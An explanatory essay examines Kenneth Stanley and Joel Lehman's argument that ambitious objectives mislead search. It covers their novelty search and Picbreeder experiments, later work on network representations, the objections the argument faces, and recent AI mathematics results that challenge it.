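# Kenneth Stanley's argument that ambitious objectives are deceptive

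## What does Stanley mean when he says ambitious objectives are deceptive?

Kenneth Stanley is a computer scientist who works on evolutionary algorithms, which search for good designs by mutating candidates and selecting among them. He taught at the University of Central Florida (UCF), led a team at OpenAI, and is now senior vice president of open-endedness at Lila Sciences, which runs automated laboratories. Joel Lehman, his former doctoral student and long-time co-author, works on the same team, according to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026). Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a final goal.

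People usually pursue a goal by measuring how close they are to it and doing more of whatever brings them closer. Stanley and Lehman are best known for arguing that this works for near goals but tends to fail for distant ones, because the steps towards a distant goal mostly do not look like progress. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) states the thesis: "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) extends it from computer science to education and research funding. They call the problem deception, by which they mean a score that misleads a search, not an AI system that lies.

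### Searches, scores and dead ends

The argument treats invention as a kind of search. A search space is the set of all candidates that a search could try, such as all possible pictures or all programs of a certain length. Such spaces are enormous. There are 2^1,000,000 possible black-and-white pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a number with about 301,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like television static. Nobody can try them all, so a search needs some guide to where to look next.

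An objective function usually guides the search by scoring each candidate, normally on its closeness to the goal. (Researchers in evolutionary computation call it a fitness function.) The search then moves toward higher scores. It may end at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, though better candidates exist elsewhere.

For example, a robot might start 30 units from its goal in a straight line. It cannot see past the walls. After each move, it learns only its new straight-line distance from the goal, and the search keeps the move only if that distance has fallen. Two routes lead out of the starting point. One is a corridor that brings the robot to 12 units from the goal, then to 5, and ends at a wall. The other is open but leads away from the goal at first, through points 38 and 45 units away, before turning back through a point 20 units away and reaching the goal.

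| Position | Straight-line distance to goal | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 4 |
| Corridor, halfway | 12 | 5 |
| Corridor, at the wall | 5 | 6 |
| Open route, first point | 38 | 3 |
| Open route, second point | 45 | 2 |
| Open route, third point | 20 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |

The search first chooses the corridor, which scores 12, over the alternative, which scores 38, because lower scores are better. It then moves to a position that scores 5, its best score so far. The only move left is back to 12, which is worse, so the search stops there.

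The right-hand column matters most because it shows the real distance to the goal, but the robot has no access to it. Each step down the corridor improved the score but lengthened the remaining route, which grew from four moves to six. The point at 45 has the worst score on the map but is two moves from the goal. Across the six positions short of the goal, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.63, so a better score generally goes with a longer route. Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest suggested in 1995 that the relation between score and real distance to the goal is a good measure of a problem's difficulty. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, take this as perhaps the clearest sign that the difficulty often comes from the score itself.

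Tolerating a few bad moves helps less than one might hope. To take the open route from the start, the search has to accept two moves in a row that worsen the score, by 8 and 7 units. Once the robot is at the wall, the search has to accept four, which worsen the score by 40 units in total before it begins to recover. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate by chance, could probably manage that on a map this small. Lehman and Stanley grant that such methods work on some problems, but expect them to fail where local optima are everywhere.

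In *Ken Stanley on Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Rutt objected that a robot could solve mazes with a very simple rule, marking where it has been and turning back when it meets the same junction twice. Stanley replied that this rule exploits knowledge of what mazes are like. His maze stands for spaces with thousands or millions of dimensions, where the searcher knows nothing except a score.

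### Two definitions of deception

The term "deceptive" is older than Stanley's argument and at first had a narrower meaning. David Goldberg, a researcher on genetic algorithms, defined it in 1987. He assumed that artificial evolution finds small genetic building blocks that score well and combines them into larger ones. A problem is deceptive in Goldberg's sense if combining these small blocks does not lead to the best solution.

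For example, suppose a design has three switches and scores 8 with all of them off, 6 with one on, 0 with two on, and 10, the maximum, with all three on. Averaged over the settings of the other two switches, any single switch scores 5 when off and 4 when on. Averaged over the settings of the third switch, any pair scores 7 with both off, 5 with both on, and 3 with only one on. Choosing the setting with the best average for each switch or pair therefore leads to the design with everything off, which scores 8, even though the design with everything on scores 10.

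In 2011, Lehman and Stanley loosened the definition, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. Goldberg's test can be applied to a table of scores before running an algorithm, whereas theirs depends on how the algorithm performs. Their definition is much broader and, as worded, covers landscapes with many small peaks as well as flat ones where the score gives no direction. It is also less precise, because it depends so much on what counts as "reasonable". They chose it to put the blame on the objective function rather than the algorithm that follows it.

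### The argument in steps

Extending the argument from a robot in a corridor to a cure for cancer requires further premises. Stanley and Lehman use the term "stepping stones" for the intermediate candidates from which a search can reach later ones. The argument is as follows.

1. An ambitious goal lies many stepping stones away from anything that exists, and nobody knows what they are.
2. The stepping stones seldom resemble the goal.
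3. An objective function rewards resemblance to the goal.

Conclusion: a search that follows the objective function will usually discard the stepping stones it needs, and will end at a local optimum.

Ambitious objectives are deceptive as much because we don't know the steps that lead to them as because they are far away. An engineer who knows the steps can reward them one after another, and researchers do train robots this way, on graded series of tasks. But Lehman and Stanley argue that designing such a series takes knowledge we lack when the goal is ambitious.

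Their example of a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk illustrates the claim about what objective functions reward. The robot's first attempts all end in a fall, so a score for distance travelled may favour the robot that falls the farthest, even though getting better at falling far doesn't prepare a robot to walk.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that stepping stones seldom resemble the goal. This claim is empirical, since one can imagine a world in which every step towards a computer looked like a slightly worse computer. Lehman and Stanley point to biology, where humans descend from flatworms but look nothing like them. They also quote John Stuart Mill, who in the 1840s listed as a fallacy the belief that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble it. Because the claim is only about what seldom happens, it supports only the conclusion that ambitious objectives are usually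 deceptive. It does not follow that an ambitious goal is unreachable, or that nobody ever reached one by aiming at it.

### The car and the vacuum tube

Stanley came to this view by accident, through a picture of a car. In 2007 he was playing with Picbreeder, a website he and his students had built. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019), a visitor saw 15 variations on an image and clicked on one, usually the most interesting, and the program produced 15 mutated versions of it. Users could publish the images they had bred, and others could continue breeding them.

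Stanley found an alien face, rather like E.T., that another user had published, and began breeding more aliens from it. Over the generations the eyes moved down the face until they looked like wheels. He then bred the image into a car. Stanley drew two lessons from this in his lecture slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment* (2014). He would never have picked the alien if he had wanted a car. He also would not have bred the alien himself, so someone with different tastes had to do it first. "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car," he said in an article by UCF (2015).

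Stanley at first suspected that this one picture was a fluke. He and his colleagues then traced the ancestry of other recognisable images on the site, including a skull, a teapot and a butterfly, and found the same pattern in nearly all of them. When they later set published images as targets for an automatic search, the search mostly failed to find them.

The book adds examples from the history of technology. The first electronic computers ran on vacuum tubes, devices that channel electric current through a vacuum, but the people who developed the tubes weren't thinking about computers. Microwave technology came from radar, where it was part of the magnetron, the tube that powered the radar sets. Nobody saw that it could be used in an oven until 1946, when Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Both stories appear in FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot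 Be Planned*, a page of long extracts from the book, alongside a much bolder hypothesis that almost no prerequisite of a major invention came from people who had that invention in mind. Two anecdotes can't support so broad a claim, and historians may dispute them, but they illustrate the mechanism well enough.

In *The Trap of the Objective* (2025), Stanley asked Jim O'Shaughnessy to imagine that someone had gathered brilliant scientists working on vacuum tubes around 1850 and told them to drop the boring tubes and build a computer. Stanley's conclusion was that the world would have ended up with neither. The vacuum tube is like the point at 45 in the corridor example, because nobody who scored inventions by their likeness to a computer would have kept it.

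### Modest objectives are exempt

Stanley told The Jim Rutt Show that only a crank would recommend giving up goals. An objective is modest, in his sense, if it is within reach of what already exists, or one stepping stone away. Someone who wants lunch can go to the refrigerator and make a sandwich. A company that wants to upgrade its software to the next version can set that as a target and measure progress towards it. His examples of ambitious objectives were curing cancer and creating AI, where he thought nobody knew the steps in between.

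The two kinds of goal differ in whether people know how to reach them, not in effort, since a software upgrade can be long and miserable work. Whether people know how to reach a goal can also change over time. Stanley's most extreme example is a project to build a computer 5,000 years ago, staffed by the cleverest people alive. They have no electricity and no reason to look for it, so they fail to build a computer and also miss whatever they would have discovered if left alone. Stanley agreed with Rutt, who observed in the same conversation that the computer was perhaps two or three steps away by about 1940. The war gave people a reason to want one, for calculating the paths of shells, and a planned effort completed the remaining steps.

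Whether a goal is ambitious therefore depends on what has already been invented. Planning is still useful when only the last few steps remain. But people at the start cannot count steps they have not discovered, so they may mistake a distant goal for a near one.

### The treasure hunter

When the stepping stones to a goal are unknown, the book recommends searching like a treasure hunter, who looks for anything of value without a fixed destination. A treasure hunter collects as many stepping stones as possible because each one might lead somewhere. On Picbreeder, these stepping stones were the published images. Individual users could have their own aims, such as making more aliens, but the site as a whole had none, and one user could turn another user's alien into a car.

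A find is worth keeping if it is interesting, and the book describes interesting ideas as those that open up new possibilities. Stanley admits that nobody can write that down as an equation, so he uses novelty as a stand-in. Almost everything interesting is novel, he told The Jim Rutt Show, though plenty of novel things are dull. A box on four wheels that people could drive around in was a fascinating idea in 1900 but would impress nobody now. A computer can measure novelty by comparing a candidate with earlier ones, and this is the basis of novelty search, the algorithm that he and Lehman built to test the argument.

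Stanley told O'Shaughnessy that people use everything they have learned to judge what is interesting, whereas judging progress towards a far-off goal depends on a future nobody can see. He therefore thinks people are mistaken when they hear his argument as a recommendation to act at random, as they often do. In the corridor, a robot that moves at random has no memory and may go up and down many times. A treasure hunter that has been to the wall once has no reason to go back. It tries 38 and then 45 because it has not been to either, and comes upon the goal without having looked for it.

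As further evidence, Stanley notes that lists of famous lucky discoveries are full of people with excellent track records, which would be odd if luck alone explained the discoveries. This is suggestive, but people with excellent track records also tend to have the laboratories where lucky accidents happen.

The treasure hunter is free to follow whatever is interesting but cannot choose which treasure to find. Stanley acknowledges that this approach is risky, suits people with resources to spare, and does not guarantee a solution to any particular problem. In his example, someone who wants to get into graduate school should not expect to do so by wandering around doing interesting things.

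## What did the novelty search and Picbreeder experiments find?

The argument rests on two sets of experiments from around 2008 to 2011. In one, Lehman and Stanley built an algorithm that ignores the goal and compared it with one that pursues it. In the other, Stanley and Brian Woolley, also at UCF, used an automatic search to try to find pictures that people had already bred on Picbreeder. These experiments are small by today's standards and now matter mainly as the historical basis for the argument. Since 2025, researchers have returned to Picbreeder with newer methods, and some of their results change how the older ones should be interpreted.

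### How novelty search works

Novelty search changes an ordinary evolutionary algorithm only in how it scores the candidates. As Lehman and Stanley describe it in *Abandoning Objectives*, it works like this:

1. The experimenter chooses a behaviour characterisation, which is a numerical description of what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, it could be the point where the robot finishes.
2. The algorithm tries out each candidate and records its behaviour.
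3. Each candidate gets a novelty score, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. Any candidate that scores above a set threshold goes into the archive permanently.
5. The candidates with the highest novelty scores reproduce, with mutations, and the cycle repeats.
6. The program checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop. The check has no effect on which candidates reproduce.

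The formula for the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the experimenter has chosen. Suppose k is 3. A robot that finishes in a dead end, 1, 2 and 3 units from where three others finished, scores 2. A robot that finishes in an empty part of the maze, with its nearest neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, scores 25. The distance to the goal appears nowhere in the calculation. The archive discourages the search from going back over old ground.

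Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search often doesn't wander forever. First, many different candidates behave in the same way, so there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. Second, they used NEAT, an algorithm Stanley had co-developed, which starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. Simple behaviours therefore tend to come first, and when those run out, a candidate has to do something more complicated to be new.

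### Mazes and a walking robot

In the maze study, a small neural network steered a simulated robot, using six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. The objective-based search scored each robot on how near the goal it finished, while novelty search scored it on how far it finished from where other robots had finished. A control gave every robot a random score. All three used NEAT with the same settings, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

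| Task | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |
| Walking robot, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials (18,274 against 56,334 on average). On the hard maze, goal-directed search worked no better than selecting at random. Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, with dead ends close to the goal, so the result shows that a sensible-looking objective can be useless as a guide, but not how often this happens.

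Novelty search also needs a limited number of ways to be different. With two outer walls removed, robots could earn high scores by driving into empty space and finishing somewhere new, without learning anything about the maze. Much of novelty search's earlier success had depended on those walls. Without them, it succeeded 5 times and objective-based search succeeded twice, a difference that could easily be chance.

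The choice of behaviour characterisation also matters, though less than one might fear. Lehman and Stanley tested several on the original hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a grid and treating all robots in a square as identical did little harm until the grid had 16 squares or fewer. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, successes fell to 11 of 40. That description treats a robot in a dead end the same as one equally far from the goal on the right route, so the second earns nothing for being somewhere new. The experimenter therefore needs to know roughly which differences in behaviour matter, even without knowing the route.

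The walking robot was a harder test. It had two legs, no torso, and no sensors except one in each foot. The objective-based search rewarded distance travelled in 15 simulated seconds, while novelty search compared the robots' positions at each second. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8 for the best from objective-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40% of the objective-based runs ended with a gait of fewer than four steps. Still, the novelty search average of about four metres in 15 seconds is poor walking. Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out the help that researchers usually give such robots, including enforced symmetry, so the experiment provides little evidence of how novelty search compares with a well-engineered objective.

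Lehman and Stanley had picked these tasks by hand, so a later experiment in their *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* is more informative. It ran each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes, whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 steps. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either objective-based search or random selection. However, all three methods did worse as the routes grew longer, and none could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes with routes longer than 80 steps.

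This supports the claim that a search that follows its objective fails when the goal is distant. It also shows that ignoring the objective is not a way to reach a particular distant goal either. Lehman and Stanley accept this, and suggest that beyond a certain difficulty, aiming for a specific goal from a random start may be futile with any method.

### Trying to find the Picbreeder images again

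Picbreeder, where Stanley bred his car, was a different kind of test. Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the point's brightness. Picbreeder draws the picture by running the network on every point. The network's nodes compute simple functions such as waves and bell curves. A bell curve is the same on both sides of zero, so a single node can make a whole picture symmetrical. NEAT grows these networks as users breed the pictures.

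In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made each of six published images the target of an automatic search. They used Picbreeder's own software, which was known to be capable of producing the images. They replaced the human user with a score that compared each candidate with the target on the brightness of every pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and gave each target 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75 out of 1.

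| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations in successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections in successful runs | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

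A failed run to evolve the Skull went through 4.5 million candidates. On Picbreeder, the Skull evolved over 74 generations of 15 images each, about 1,100 images in total, and its ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

This comparison makes Picbreeder look better than it should, because the 1,100 images leave out everything users bred elsewhere on the site, and because Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull after it had turned up. If the site started again from nothing, its users would probably never breed that skull. Woolley and Stanley note that even someone trying to breed it would find it virtually impossible. They answer that Picbreeder's real achievement is to keep producing interesting pictures, and that no single one matters much.

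To check whether the score was a bad way to compare images, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct network structure for the Simple image, leaving only five connection weights to find. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded. They also claim that a better score would have done worse. For about the first seven generations, the ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a score that measured resemblance more accurately would have rated them even lower. In the one run that did find the Eye again, the intermediate pictures looked like eyes, and Woolley and Stanley think this is why it took thousands of generations.

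The reasoning is sound if "better" means a more faithful measure of resemblance. But they didn't try other scores, and one that also rewarded symmetry, for example, might have helped. Distance alone can't explain the failures, because all 20 runs also missed the Warp, which a user had reached in only five generations.

Even the successful runs produced larger networks than the originals, with about four to five times as many connections for the two simplest targets. Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the score for resemblance, which rewards small local repairs that each add a bit of structure, so the network ends up as a patchwork. Objective-based search also produced networks about three times as large as those from novelty search on the medium maze and the walking task.

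### The same picture from a different network

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) examined what happens inside the networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They trained new networks to draw the Skull, the Butterfly and an apple by gradient descent, the standard way to train modern AI, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its error.

With the Skull's original network structure and random starting weights, gradient descent got stuck in local optima in all three attempts. Kumar and colleagues then rearranged the structure into regular layers, with each node connected to every node in the next layer. With this layered structure, gradient descent reproduced all three pictures almost perfectly.

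This weakens the most dramatic part of the 2011 result. Selecting for resemblance to the Skull failed in every one of Woolley and Stanley's runs, but it worked well once the search method and the network changed. Whether an objective is deceptive therefore depends on the search method and the search space as well as the objective itself.

Kumar and colleagues argue that this kind of success can be superficial. They could display each node's output as an image. In the Picbreeder Skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the gradient-descent copy, the nodes show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the copy usually just distorts the picture.

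They call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate pieces of the network handle what should be one idea, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a "unified factored representation". They think the order of discovery explains the difference. The Skull's ancestors became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, well before they looked like a skull, and everything later built on that symmetry.

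The contrast comes from only three pictures, and Picbreeder differed in more than its lack of a goal. Its networks also started small and grew, and the people choosing the pictures probably liked symmetry. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much each factor matters. They take Woolley and Stanley's bloated networks as a sign that the objective is the cause, because those networks also grew from small ones but were evolved toward an objective.

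Extending the findings from these pictures to large language models is more speculative. One of their examples is that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but failed with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. That could mean that its internal organisation had improved, or only that more training data had covered such cases.

Two papers from November 2026 extend this work. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the internal difference has practical consequences. They repeatedly trained networks to change part of a pattern and then change it back, and measured the damage to the rest of the pattern. Picbreeder networks showed much less damage than networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The advantage depends on the change suiting the network's organisation,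 since a change that is incompatible or too large can break it.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, asked whether gradient descent could produce the better kind of network directly. They added a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal patterns, and trained the first to be easy to compress as well as accurate. A network trained this way to draw the Butterfly had visibly more regular internals. They also used the method to train a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on division in modular arithmetic. It learned to solve problems outside its training set in about a twelfth of the steps needed with only weight decay, a standard technique.

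Kumar and colleagues had hinted that good representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard and colleagues, who again include Lehman and Stanley, suggest that gradient descent with a suitable extra term may be enough. If that holds up in larger models, the remedy for bad representations would be to improve the objective rather than abandon it.

### Picbreeder without people

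People chose all the pictures on the original site, so its success might owe as much to human taste as to the absence of a goal. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the users with a vision-language model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model picked a published image or a random starting set, bred it for 20 generations without being given a target, and published and titled the result. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and had six repeats.

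They measured how closely the published images resembled 1,824 common objects, and how much the images varied in appearance and meaning. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Who chose the images | Common objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
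| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

In the standard set-up, the model produced recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but its images were hardly more varied than those chosen at random. It kept choosing the same subjects and published dozens of near-identical images, including many foxes and fishbones. When it was given more of its own recent choices, it filled some archives with images of soda can tops. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 and repeated subjects even more.

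Mixing random choices with the model's own increased variety, but too many random choices made the pictures less recognisable. Giving the model 1,000 different personality descriptions brought the variety scores close to the human ones. But 10–20% of the images in the resulting archives were noisy patterns that meant nothing to a human viewer, so the scores overstate the improvement.

Reproducing what happened on Picbreeder therefore took more than removing the objective, because the results also depended on who was choosing the images. This fits Stanley's view that someone searching without an objective needs a good sense of what is interesting, but it makes the method harder to automate than it appeared from the novelty search experiments.

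The two systems also took different routes to a car. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car, so most of its stepping stones were already car-related. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle and colleagues, 2026), compares three networks that draw a skull, one bred by humans, one bred by the model and one copy trained by gradient descent. Changing a single weight in the model's network usually left the image looking like a skull, which wasn't true of the gradient-descent copy. But single weights in the model's network didn't control the mouth and eyes as cleanly as they did in the human-bred network.

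## Which objections does the argument face, and can it answer them?

### Is the thesis true by definition?

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if a reasonable search fails to reach it, and Stanley calls it ambitious if nobody knows the stepping stones that lead to it. These definitions make the argument close to a tautology, because searches usually miss goals that nobody knows how to reach. A defender can also explain away any counterexample. If someone aims at a distant goal and reaches it, the defender can say the goal was modest, and if someone designs a score that works, the defender can say they already knew the stepping stones. Woolley and Stanley come close to the second reply when they compare designing a good score to knowing the stepping stones in advance.

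The argument can avoid circularity if ambition is measured before anyone checks whether the search succeeded. In their test on random mazes, Lehman and Stanley used the length of the shortest route, which a computer can work out before any robot moves. Goal-directed search could have done well on the long mazes, but it did badly, as did every other method. Woolley and Stanley used target pictures that the same software had already produced, so the targets were known to be reachable. When gradient descent later copied the Skull almost perfectly by following only an objective, the result counted against the thesis, which could not have happened if the thesis were true by definition.

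Inventions are harder to test, because nobody can calculate the route to a cure for cancer. For a fair test, experts would have to list goals in advance and record whether anyone could describe the steps to each one. Years later, someone would check which goals had been reached and whether the people who reached them had been aiming at them. It would count against Stanley's argument if people often reached goals by aiming at them when nobody could describe the steps at the start. The book includes no such test of its historical cases, so the charge of circularity is much stronger against them than against the experiments.

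### Isn't novelty an objective too?

A natural objection is that novelty search has an objective like any other algorithm, because it also tries to raise a score. Lehman and Stanley reply that they use "objective" to mean a point or set of points that the search is meant to reach. Novelty does not specify such a point. It compares a candidate with what the search has already found and does not measure overall progress.

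The score also changes during the search. Finishing in an empty part of the maze earns a high score only until other robots have finished nearby, whereas an endpoint's distance from a fixed target stays the same. This is a real difference between the two measures, although the reply is also partly a choice of words.

It does less to answer a related complaint, that the experimenter brings in knowledge of the goal by choosing the behaviour characterisation. In the maze study, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it finished, and the goal was also a place to finish, so novelty search was exploring a space that contained the goal. Knowing which two numbers to record also helps a lot because it keeps that space small. Dividing each side into 10 gives 100 squares to fill, whereas a description made of ten numbers, divided the same way, gives 10 billion cells.

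David Wolpert and William Macready showed in the 1990s that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Lehman and Stanley cite this theorem to argue that no cleverer algorithm can overcome deception in general. But the theorem also applies to novelty search, which can outperform other methods only if what it assumes about the problem is true. It assumes that behaviour that is new, as the experimenter has chosen to describe behaviour, tends to lead towards a solution.

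The best defence is that choosing what to record assumes less than choosing an objective function. Someone can record where a robot stops without knowing which way it should go. That holds for mazes and walking robots, but it is unclear what someone searching for a cure for cancer would record.

### Giving up the goal does not deliver it

Novelty search could not reliably solve the longest mazes. Lehman and Stanley admit that it "pales" beside what natural evolution has achieved. *Review Essay*, an entry in a 2026 book review contest, illustrates the problem with an infinite maze, where a search for novelty will probably never reach any particular spot.

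Woolley and Stanley report that people who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly on Picbreeder also generally got nowhere. Novices whom the researchers encouraged to start without expectations often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations, usually by branching from someone else's picture.

Evidence that people fail to reach a goal by aiming for it therefore doesn't show that they would reach it by not aiming. Lehman and Stanley claim only that people who stop aiming will find something good.

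Finding something valuable is easier than finding one particular thing. *A Review of "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned"*, published by the software company Atomic Object, compares the thesis to the method of a film detective, who reasons that anyone looking for one specific thing has poor odds, while anyone looking for anything at all is sure to find something. The review adds that somebody still has to sift the finds and recognise the valuable one. Even a valuable find may not replace what people wanted. A Picbreeder visitor who wanted an alien can be happy with a car, but an unplanned invention such as the microwave oven doesn't meet a health ministry's need for a malaria vaccine.

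Stanley's indirect answer is that treasure hunters' discoveries eventually bring some distant goals close enough to aim at. This is reasonably good advice for a whole society or a large research field, which can wait and where it matters little which discovery comes first. It is much less useful to someone who has to solve a particular problem by a deadline.

### Hindsight and the Moon landing

The book's historical cases are all successes, and the Atomic Object reviewer complains that Stanley asserts them without trying to validate them. Even if every case is accurate, they can't show that aiming is a bad strategy, because comparing strategies requires counting the failures too, and most failures leave little record. Suppose 1,000 people follow their curiosity and 10 of them produce a great invention, while 20 people set out to make one and 2 succeed. Ten of the twelve great inventions then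 come from people who weren't aiming, even though those who aimed succeeded 10% of the time and the others only 1%.

Directed programmes have also produced some famous successes. In 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon, nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit. NASA achieved the goal eight years later.

*Review Essay* gives the reply that Stanley and Lehman would probably give. NASA faced serious unknowns, but it could break much of the task into engineering problems. When Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon in 1865, nobody could have done it. By 1961 there were rockets, and a person had already orbited the Earth. The stepping stones were in place, so the Moon landing was a modest objective in Stanley's sense, even though it was expensive and dangerous.

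This is a good reply because it doesn't depend on the landing having succeeded. Engineers could list the missing pieces in 1961, and anyone could have checked the list. But accepting this reply means accepting that a goal can be modest even if it takes eight years and includes steps nobody has tried. Many of the goals that governments and companies set are modest by that standard, so the warning about objectives doesn't apply to them.

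Sorting discoveries into planned and unplanned can be misleading, as penicillin shows. Alexander Fleming found it by accident but couldn't purify it into a usable drug. A team led by Howard Florey did much of that work with a clear goal, so a historian could count penicillin as either planned or unplanned.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Other stated problems had already been solved that year. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as both simple to explain and mathematically deep.

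In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That is a success rate of around one in eleven. The failures are counted here, unlike in the book's history.

These results challenge Stanley's argument. People had written the problems down in advance, as a fair test requires, and the Riemann hypothesis looked ambitious until it was proved. Three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Claude had just tried to prove it and failed, but had made significant progress on a related problem about primes. In Stanley's story, scientists in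 1850 who aim too far ahead end up with neither the computer nor the vacuum tube. Here, a failed attempt at a distant goal produced something valuable, and a later attempt reached the goal.

Aiming at an objective didn't confine the models to the obvious route either. Physics World describes another Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years without success. Mathematicians had always started from Erdős's own framing, which used probability theory. The model took a different approach, which led to a proof less than a page long.

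This can also be read in Stanley's favour. A model trained on a vast range of text has absorbed mathematics that people wrote over centuries for all sorts of reasons. It is like a Picbreeder visitor who arrives when the site is already full of published images. On this view, the stepping stones to a proof already existed, but no one person knew enough of them to put them together. Training gave the model enough of them to turn an ambitious goal into a modest one.

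A search for a proof also has a fixed goal but no deceptive objective function to follow. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but it can't measure how close a partial proof is to the theorem. Claude must have chosen its direction in some other way, probably using a sense of what looks promising that it learned in training. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

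Both points are plausible, but they defend the thesis by narrowing it. If broad training can turn the most famous open problem in mathematics into a modest objective, then "ambitious" covers much less than it did in 2015, and nobody can say in advance how much less. The idea that the stepping stones came from people with other goals is also only partly true here, since some of that mathematics came from people trying to prove the hypothesis. The results weaken the practical advice most, because someone who had declined to aim a model at the Riemann hypothesis on the grounds that nobody knew the steps would have been wrong.

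Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a finished proof quickly and with certainty. Nobody can check a cancer treatment that way, so success with theorems doesn't show that pursuing an objective directly will work as well in medicine.

Stanley does not seem to have commented publicly on the proof. The closest thing to a response is a job posting for his team at Lila Sciences, *Machine Learning Scientist, Open-Endedness (Level Flexible)*, which contrasts the "derivative creativity" of current models with a continuing chain of "deep transformative creativity". The team wants systems that do more than solve the problems they are given.

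Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to this kind of distinction. Less than a week after the news of the proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI can't be truly creative because it has never posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. The charge is less fair to Stanley, who was arguing for systems without a set goal well over a decade earlier. But he also argued that pursuing ambitious goals directly tends to fail, and pointing out that AI doesn't yet pose great questions doesn't answer the counterexamples to that claim.

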